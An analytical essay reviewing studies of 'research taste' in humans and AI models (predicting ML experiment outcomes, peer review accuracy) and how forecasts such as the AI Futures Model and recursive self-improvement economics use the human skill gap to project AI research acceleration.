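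Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of foresight in AI models in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They asked five models to predict the score after each of 288 changes that models had proposed to solutions for eight machine-learning contests. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions explained 49% of the variance in outcomes (a correlation of 0.7), while those of the weakest model, Kimi K3, explained 13% (a correlation of 0.36). If ideas varied as much as in the table, Opus 5.5's picks would be worth about 1.8 times as much as Kimi K3's for the same number of experiments. Choosing experiments in a lab may be harder, because half of the 288 changes were meant to worsen the score, and a harmful change is probably easier to recognize than the best of several good ones.

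Random variation between runs limits how accurate any forecast can be. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments, and divided each error by the average change between successive scores earlier in the same run. They estimated that even a forecaster who knew the average result of every experiment would have an error of at least 0.211. Guessing that the score would not change from the last experiment gave an average error of 0.608, and guessing that it would equal the best score so far gave 0.561.

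Models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and that limit. So Opus 5.5 could beat the human experts in TasteVal even though AI models still mispredict many results. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't ask people to predict the same results, so the test doesn't show whether the strongest experts were also the best at predicting.

### Experts against published results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of AI researchers' foresight. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting around a model's safety training, and asked which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs on language models. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each judgment. Their majority vote was right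 for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%.

This result is weaker evidence against taste than it seems. With only 45 pairs, the confidence interval runs from about 34% to 64%, so researchers who would get 60% right in the long run could easily have scored this low. The pairs were also unusually difficult. A model that Wen and colleagues trained on past results was right on 77% of their full set of 1,585 pairs but only 64.4% of these 45.

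Difficulty matters because foresight is most useful when ideas differ greatly in value. Suppose an expert's estimate of each idea is typically off by one standard deviation of the ideas' true values. Given a pair of ideas, the expert would pick the better one 92% of the time if their true values were two standard deviations apart, 76% if they were one apart, and 53% if they were a tenth apart. Published papers leave out most of the ideas that failed completely or that researchers rejected without a test. A researcher who avoids those ideas saves many GPU-hours, but a test that uses only published ideas doesn't measure that saving.

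Still, the study doesn't show that the experts had useful foresight about these pairs. When Wen and colleagues counted only the most accurate researcher on each topic, the score rose to 60%. But each topic had about nine pairs, and the best of five people guessing by coin toss would get 69% of nine pairs right on average.

The researchers did share some opinions. Each agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward it. The researchers shared a preference for mathematically complex ideas, which often led them to choose the complex idea when it was the worse one. A lab that chose experiments by vote could repeat this mistake many times.

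Predicting which idea will win is also different from choosing which experiment to run. Suppose one idea has a 90% chance of saving 1% of a lab's compute, and another has a 10% chance of saving 20%. The safer idea will probably do better, but the risky one saves more on average (2% compared with 0.9%). A researcher who prefers risky ideas with large potential gains would do badly at predicting winners but might still have the highest yield in the lab.

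It also helps to know which results are predictable. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, experts predicted about 20% of outcomes correctly. Their accuracy ranged from 5% on the questions they considered impossible to predict to 80% on those they considered most predictable. A researcher who could judge predictability this well could skip experiments with predictable results and use the GPU-hours on the uncertain ones.

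### When experts disagree

Much AI safety research concerns risks from future systems, so there is often no result to check a judgment against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test from Anthropic's fellowship program, therefore measured how often researchers agree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four people scoring each proposal. When one of them preferred one proposal to another, the others agreed only 53% of the time.

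Agreement this low is compatible with useful judgment. If one proposal really is better, and two people each recognize this with probability *p*, independently of each other, they agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The formula gives 53% when *p* is about 62%. In the earlier example, someone who is right that often would choose ideas worth almost twice as much as a typical idea. Two people agree less often than either is right, because an error by either one can make them disagree. The formula doesn't show that the researchers were right 62% of the time, since people can also agree because they share a mistake.

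A study of journal editors also found low agreement but better-than-chance judgments. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026), 48 editors and editorial board members read short pitches of management research and guessed which of four tiers of journal had published each one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within the study's human panels was only 0.03 to 0.05. The editors' majority vote was still right 41.6% of the time, when guessing at random would be right 25% of the time. Journal tiers measure what a field rewards rather than whether an idea was correct, so this is evidence that editors can predict career success as much as scientific success.

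Baig and colleagues looked for conditions under which the safety researchers agreed more. The researchers discussed their scores in pairs and revised them, and Baig and colleagues compared the revised scores with those of people outside the discussion. Agreement was only 49% across all judgments, so discussion alone did not help. It was 68% for judgments that someone described as strongly confident, but that figure comes from just 65 comparisons. Counting only those confident judgments where the proposals were also at least two points apart raised agreement to 83%, as one would expect if people judge large differences better than small ones.

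The final test has 92 pairs that meet both conditions. Baig and colleagues put human accuracy on it at 77%, while the best AI model they tried, Fable 5, scored 60%. They estimated human accuracy by comparing each preferred answer with scores picked at random from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion. On the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83%. Both human figures come from clear cases, so they overstate how well researchers would agree on the close decisions that take up a manager's time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the figures also measure agreement rather than success.

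In the recorded discussions, disagreement often had little to do with taste. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. In 23%, they disagreed about what would happen, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. These predictions are the part of taste that experiments can check, and researchers whose predictions are often right should waste fewer GPU-hours.

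### Do senior researchers predict better?

Labs might give senior researchers more compute because they expect senior researchers to choose better experiments. Evidence from economics gives little support for this expectation. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and other people to forecast how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort on a task. Forecasters with more citations, higher academic rank or more relevant experience were no more accurate. Experts as a group had smaller errors than non-experts, but were no better at ranking the incentives from most to least effective, which is the skill needed to choose among experiments.

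However, some people forecast results better than others. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects, 66 of which had results. People who forecast well in one study tended to forecast well in others, but expertise in a project's field did not improve accuracy.

Confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy. Higher confidence was associated with greater accuracy in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, but with lower accuracy in the larger collection of forecasts. The experts in *SciPredict* knew which questions they could answer, but that finding compares answers from the same person. A confident researcher may therefore know which of their own ideas is strongest without having better ideas than a less confident colleague.

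Past accuracy should be a better guide to who can predict results than seniority or confidence. An AI lab could ask everyone to predict the result before each experiment and compare the predictions with what happened, without using any GPU-hours. Someone who correctly predicts which of two ideas will win 60% of the time would need about 100 predictions to score two standard errors above chance. Predictions about colleagues' experiments would count too, so people with small compute budgets could also show that they have good taste.

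The average of many forecasts may be better still. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. A lab might therefore get much of a star researcher's foresight by averaging predictions from ordinary researchers. Averaging helps only when people make different mistakes, and the majority vote in Wen and colleagues' study may have done so badly because the voters made similar ones.

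### What grant reviewers can predict

Reviewers at NIH, the American biomedical funder, make similar predictions when they score applications. New Things Under the Sun's *What does peer review know?* describes a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, who followed more than 100,000 projects that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Projects with better scores led to more papers, patents and citations. This held even among applicants in the same field and year with similar publication records and institutions, so the reviewers learned something from the proposals beyond the applicants' track records.

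Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, replied that this was little help with the decisions NIH now faces, because many of the older grants had scores too poor to be funded today. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20% of applications. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the variance in productivity. Given one grant with more citations than the median and one with fewer, choosing the grant with the better score would pick the more cited one about 54% of the time. Even among grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

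Both results can be true. New Things Under the Sun suggests that the studies differ because Fang and colleagues analyzed raw citation counts, which a few enormous successes can dominate. It concludes that the scores carry some information, but not much. Looking only at the top 20% of applications also makes reviewers appear worse than they are, because the scores there are so similar. If scores and results follow bell curves, a score that explains 1% of the variance in results within the top 20% explains about 4% across all applications. That is still low, but by the earlier table even 1% (a correlation of 0.1) could mean that the best-rated of ten ideas is about 1.2 times as valuable as a typical one.

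NIH reviewers could distinguish stronger from weaker proposals to some extent. In 2009 an economic stimulus program gave NIH money for projects that it would normally have rejected. Park, Lee and Kim (2015, also described in New Things Under the Sun) compared these with the projects that NIH funded as usual. The usual projects had a 7% chance of producing one of the 5% most cited papers, and the stimulus projects had a 4% chance.

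If reviewers can hardly rank good proposals, a funder loses little by choosing among them at random. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% and that NIH then fund some of them by lottery, as New Zealand's health research council does in one of its programs. A lottery for extra GPU-hours would also let an AI lab measure the effect of compute separately from skill, because the winners would on average be as skilled as the losers and the lab could compare their later results.

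However, grant reviewers may be a poor guide to how well AI researchers can predict results. Reviewers judge plans that take years, and rarely learn in detail how the projects turned out. AI researchers who test a change to a language model can learn within days whether a prediction was right, so they have far more chances to improve.

### Choosing questions and designing studies

In Hall and Myers' test, SnyderBench, the newest AI models were better at designing studies than at choosing questions. Human and AI judges compared proposals from 19 AI models against condensed versions of published papers by the political scientist James Snyder, without knowing which was which. They decided which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

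GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten his more than half the time. The result for questions is harder to interpret, because Hall and Myers found that the human graders did not consistently agree on how good the questions were. The models may lack judgment about what matters, or there may be no shared standard for them to meet. The comparison is also demanding, because Snyder's papers were highly cited successes rather than a random sample of his ideas.

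*IdeaTaste* suggests a different division, since the models it tested came closer to researchers' broad directions than to their specific approaches. Overall, the models' proposals matched researchers' 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper. This is evidence that the models' unusual ideas were mostly weak, rather than good ideas that researchers had missed.

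Models seem to design studies well in one test but choose approaches poorly in the other, possibly because choosing a good approach requires predicting results. A grader can see from a written plan whether a study of politics separates cause from coincidence, but nobody can tell just by reading whether a new way to train a model will work.

These tests measure AI models, so they are only indirect evidence about people. If the abilities are also separate in people, a lab could have a colleague choose problems for someone who predicts results well but chooses unimportant problems. This could raise that person's yield without extra compute.

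### How experiments build taste

Seeing past results seems to improve judgment. GPT-4.1 was right for 51.9% of Wen and colleagues' pairs, hardly better than chance. After they trained it on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, its accuracy rose to 77%. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering did not help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that even small models can beat leading ones at this kind of prediction after training on past outcomes. In Gong and colleagues' study, a small model trained on publication records was right 59.2% of the time, much more often than the editors.

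Reasoning can add to this knowledge in more recent models. Opus 5.5, which Bansal and colleagues did not train on past results, explained 35% of the variance at its lowest reasoning setting and 49% at its highest. More reasoning didn't help the two weakest models.

People have fewer results to learn from than a model does. A researcher who sees 100 experiments a year would need 60 years to see 6,000. The researcher may learn more from each experiment, but access to experiments could still limit how quickly their taste improves.

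Researchers' knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who knows which training settings suited the models of 2022 may misjudge which settings suit current ones. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in 2021, on the same 6,000 pairs, it improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that outdated knowledge was part of the reason, although GPT-3.5 was also a weaker model in general.

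Taste therefore resembles a stock that grows as a researcher sees experiments and shrinks as the field moves on:

next year's stock = (1 − *d*) × this year's stock + experiments seen

Here *d* is the share of experience that becomes useless each year. If *d* is 30% and a researcher sees 100 experiments a year, the stock settles at 100/0.3, or about 333.

Suppose that researchers A and B are equally talented and both start with a stock of 333, and that a manager arbitrarily doubles A's compute. A now sees 200 experiments a year, and after three years has a stock of 552, which is 66% more than B's. By then A has better taste and would beat B in a test that gave both the same GPU-hours. If the manager then gives both 100 experiments a year, A's lead shrinks to 23% after another three years.

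A lab that allocates compute by skill would not equalize their budgets, however. Let skill be the stock raised to a power *b*, so that a larger *b* means experience matters more, and let output be skill × (GPU-hours)^*a*. The best division for this year's results then gives each person compute in proportion to

stock^(*b*/(1 − *a*))

If someone has twice as much compute as a colleague for long enough, their stock will also become twice as large. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, the lab should then give them only 1.5 times as much compute, so the gap gradually closes. If *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.4, it should give them 2.5 times as much, which increases their stock further and justifies an even larger share later.

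The gap grows whenever *a* + *b* is greater than 1. Two equally talented people could then end up with very different skill because one had a lucky result or a generous manager early on. Every later decision to favor that person would raise the lab's output for the year. A fair test would show a real difference in skill, but the original cause would be a difference in compute.

How strong this process is depends on who sees the results. If A's extra experiments teach only A, the gap in taste grows. If the lab shares all its results, including failures, B can learn from them too, though reading about an experiment probably teaches less than designing it and being surprised by the outcome. Conversely, a senior manager who was once an excellent researcher but no longer follows experiments closely may keep the authority to allocate compute after losing some of the taste that earned it.

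## How forecasts turn the human skill gap into a number

If the best AI researchers make several times as much progress as their colleagues with the same compute, an AI that matches them could speed up a lab's progress without extra chips, and a better one could speed it up further. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how much human researchers differ in this skill. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* quotes a related argument from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, that limited hardware and slow experiments will sharply reduce the returns to automating research unless AI gets better at choosing experiments.

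### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, turned this idea into a formula. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, or AI Futures Model, has three stages. AI first takes over all of a lab's coding, then matches the research taste of the lab's best human researcher, then surpasses it. The last milestone is superintelligence, an AI that is ahead of the best humans at nearly every mental task by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

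In the model, a lab's progress depends on its research effort:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding labor and experiment compute, and returns to compute diminish. By default, doubling compute raises throughput by at most 57% (2^0.65). A lab with twice the taste, however, here gets twice the research effort from the same chips. To match a fourfold gain in taste with compute alone, a lab would need at least eight times as many chips. Once AI does all the coding, compute limits throughput, so better taste becomes the main way to speed up research without buying more chips.

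In the model, human taste follows a lognormal distribution, with the median researcher set at 1. In the December 2025 version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile had a taste of 3.7. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Eli Lifland raised his estimate to 4 after seeing early results from Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, although they did not measure the gap between a median researcher and a top one. Daniel Kokotajlo also uses 4, and Brendan Halstead uses 4.35.

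With a gap of 4, each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.57. A survey of 12 people gives some support to the assumption that taste is lognormal, under which a standard deviation should have the same effect near the top as lower down. Their answers implied that the effect of each standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the best researcher was 1.01 times the effect between the median and the best if they had a group of 1,000 researchers in mind, or 0.95 times if they had 100 in mind. But these are 12 people's impressions, and anyone who judges colleagues partly by their track records will count some of the colleagues' compute and luck as taste.

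The assumed gap is still modest compared with gaps in published output. With a gap of 4, the top 10% of researchers would produce about 20% of the results if everyone had the same compute and luck. In the Polish data, the top 10% produce 45.5%, and a lognormal that fits this share puts the 99.9th percentile at about 37 times the median, rather than 4. Researchers at one AI lab are probably more alike than a country's scientists, but the model clearly does not treat the whole gap in output as a gap in taste.

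### Five researchers' guesses

Another set of guesses comes from Forethought's interviews with five AI researchers in March 2024. The researchers considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. They estimated how much various improvements would speed up their projects.

| Researcher | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better division of people and chips |
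|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | Less than fixing all bugs | More than fixing all bugs | About as much as fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 2–4× | 10× | 10–100× |
| 4 | 2–5× | "Massively" faster | Little effect |
| 5 | 10–15% | 15–20% | 5% |

The first two columns of estimates refer to the experimental part of a project, and the last column refers to the whole project. Researcher 2 thought that fixing all bugs would make experiments 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

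Two of the five expected better design to speed up experiments at least twofold, and two expected 15% or less. One said that designing experiments almost optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", and one argued that random variation in results limits how good anyone can be at choosing experiments. Another suggested that the value of experiments follows a power law, so researchers who chose better would run more of the most valuable ones.

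They disagreed even more about how much labs lose by allocating people and chips badly, with estimates from 5% to a hundredfold. The copies were no more skilled than the originals, so the answers are estimates of what more thought might add, not of how much researchers differ in skill. Forethought's respondents estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI progress would speed up by 2 to 20 times overall.

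### Averaging taste across a lab

The AI Futures Model calculates a lab's average taste by replacing every human whose taste is below the AI's, then averaging the taste of the AI and the remaining humans. With a gap of 4, an all-human lab has an average taste of about 1.1. If an AI with the taste of a 99.9th-percentile researcher replaced everyone, the average would rise to 4, and the lab would get about 3.6 times as much research effort from the same throughput.

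An average arguably gives too little weight to the people who set a lab's direction. In the December version, the top 0.3% of researchers contribute only about 1.1% of a lab's taste (0.3% × 3.7). But at OpenAI, Chen and Pachocki ranked about 300 projects, so their judgment affected far more than their own experiments.

If the top 1% of researchers, whose taste averages about 3.3, choose the direction for half of a lab's experiments, the lab's effective taste is already about 2.2. An AI with a taste of 4 would then raise research effort only 1.8-fold. Using the average taste across all researchers as the baseline may therefore understate how well labs already choose experiments and overstate what they would gain from an AI that only matches their best people.

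The model's developers accepted that the average was too simple. They had planned to try another way of combining people's taste but ran out of time. They said a more faithful version would need an experiment budget for each human and AI, which would be complicated. It would also require data on each researcher's GPU-hours, which no lab has published.

### Beyond the best human

The AI Futures Model measures AI's taste on the same scale as people's, in standard deviations above the human median. AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) doubles. In August, Lifland raised his estimate of this rate by about 10%, and Kokotajlo's estimate is about 30% higher than Lifland's new one.

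If a researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median has four times the median's taste, an AI three times as far above the median would have 4³, or 64, times the median's taste. No human has been that far above the median, so nobody knows whether such a researcher would get 64 times as much from each experiment. The developers reply that the model also sets an upper limit on taste, so growth slows well above the human range, and that the exponential is a good approximation near the human range. The survey of 12 people can support only the claim about the approximation.

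### The taste-only singularity

In the model's fastest scenarios, better taste alone keeps shortening the time that AI's capabilities take to double, with no extra compute and no better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Whether it happens depends on two numbers. One is *m*, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The other is *β*, which measures how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. If *S* is the efficiency of the software and all compute stays fixed, then

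growth rate of *S* ∝ taste ÷ *S*^*β* ∝ *S*^(*m* − *β*)

Progress accelerates if *m* is larger than *β*. For example, with *m* = 1.2 and *β* = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first. With *m* = 0.8, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last. The August update also makes very fast progress less likely by including the time labs need to train new models with each improvement.

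*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues from the range of taste among humans that taste could rise far enough for this to happen. It suggests that the very best researchers may have about ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, although their brains, genes and experience are almost the same. The best also show no sign of being near a limit. A much larger human population should therefore include people ten times better still, and AI systems should be able to go further, because they can differ from brains much more than brains differ from one another.

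But the best researchers have brains, genes and experience very similar to those of other good researchers, which is also a reason to doubt that their taste differs tenfold. A difference in compute, or an early success that brought more compute, could produce the same gap in results without a large mental difference. The tenfold figure is also far larger than the AI Futures Model's. With the model's spread, about one person in 14 billion would have ten times the taste of a 90th-percentile researcher.

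The absence of a limit is somewhat stronger evidence, since nothing suggests that human brains are the best possible at choosing experiments. But room for improvement does not show how fast AI will improve. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the argument, accepted that taste could raise the returns to better algorithms. He suggested that a tenfold improvement in algorithms might be worth about 20 times as much AI research labor, rather than ten times, but had no strong view on the size of the effect. He thought that training AI to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments was a promising way to improve its taste.

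### Replacing the guess with TasteVal's trend

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what TasteVal's results would imply for the AI Futures Model. They compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into a single scale. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in ECI. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, taste doubles about every 8 points.

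| Result from 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. The extrapolations assume that the recent trend continues, that the parts of taste TasteVal does not measure improve equally fast, and that taste improves as quickly in large-scale research as on tasks that use a single chip. The 95% interval for the doubling is 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's 8. Before December 2025, a doubling took 15.7 points.

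The substitution is also complicated because TasteVal measures a compute multiplier, whereas taste in the AI Futures Model is an output multiplier. The two match if halving the GPU-hours needed to reach a result, and so the time it takes on one chip, doubles the pace of research. If halving the GPU-hours helps only as much as doubling the number of chips, it raises research effort by at most 57%. Taste in the model's sense would then double about every 7.1 points, and most of the difference from Kokotajlo's settings would disappear.

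### A forecast without a human skill gap

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more human labor or training compute. Their answer does not depend on how much human researchers differ. It multiplies three effects:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

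They set the first at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5 because multiplying training compute by *e* (about 2.7) raises ECI by about 6.5 points, and they treat better algorithms as equivalent to more training compute. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.154, so each extra ECI point has to increase research effort by about 15%.

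Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per ECI point. Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, and spreading that gain over the 16 ECI points between two Claude models gives ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09. The economists think the engineers' figure is probably too high, but also that the effect of each point is growing. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and a first draft.

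The number closest to a return on researcher quality is *γ*, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 0.15 to 0.3:

effective AI researchers = number of AI researchers × e^(*γ* × ECI)

With *γ* = 0.15, a one-point rise in ECI is worth the same as 16% more AI researchers, and with *γ* = 0.3, 35% more. The range for *γ* comes from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson of how far using more compute to run a model can make up for less training. The study did not measure how much better a top human researcher is than a median one. Cunningham and colleagues add that the data are out of date, and that the calculation combines two studies with different tasks and generations of models.

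In this model, *γ* affects research only through the share of spending that goes to running AI researchers, and labs have not disclosed that share. At *γ* = 0.3, it would have to be about half for progress to sustain itself. If *γ* were 0.15, progress would fall just short of sustaining itself even if the whole budget went to running AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste to future work, so Jaffe and Sherburn added it. A doubling every 4.6 points makes experiment compute about 15% more effective per point (ln 2 ÷ 4.6 = 0.151). For a lab in which AI does all the research, the condition becomes

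*γ* × share spent on AI researchers + 0.151 × share spent on experiments > 0.154

If the lab divides its spending equally, *γ* has to exceed about 0.16. Jaffe and Sherburn give a threshold of about 0.21 because it is high enough for almost any division of spending in which AI researchers get more than about 5%. Most of the estimated range for *γ* is above 0.21. The result depends heavily on full automation. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, only values in the upper half of the range are high enough, and none are once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

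### If part of the gap is compute or luck

Suppose a lab's top researchers produce four times as much as its median ones, and a forecaster uses 4 as the gap in taste. If the lab divides its compute to maximize results and output grows with the square root of compute, the top researchers are only twice as skilled, and extra compute accounts for the rest. If everyone instead has the same compute but luck accounts for half the variance in the logarithm of output, the gap in taste is about 2.7.

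The table shows how each correction changes the forecast. It starts from the example with *m* = 1.2 and *β* = 1 and from Kokotajlo's 8 ECI points per doubling. The rate at which AI gains standard deviations stays the same.

| | The whole gap is taste | Half the variance is luck | Compute follows skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top researcher's taste, relative to the median | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Gain in research effort if AI matches the top researcher | 3.6× | 2.5× | 2.0× |
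| ECI points per doubling of AI's taste | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| Length of each software doubling, relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.32 |

With either correction, progress slows instead of accelerating. AI still leads people by the same number of standard deviations, but each one is worth less. A small change in the assumed human gap can therefore determine whether a taste-only singularity happens, at least when *m* and *β* are as close as in this example. Lifland and colleagues intend their estimates to describe taste alone, so they may already have allowed for compute and luck. The correction matters to the extent that they judged taste by researchers' results.

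A smaller human gap has a different effect if the forecaster measures AI's taste directly. At TasteVal's rate, an AI that starts level with the median researcher must gain 9.2 ECI points to match a top researcher who is four times as good, but only 4.6 to match one who is twice as good. Lifland and colleagues use 15 points a year as the current pace, at which the larger gain takes about seven months and the smaller one under four. With a smaller gap, AI would overtake the best researchers sooner, but overtaking them would speed up research less.
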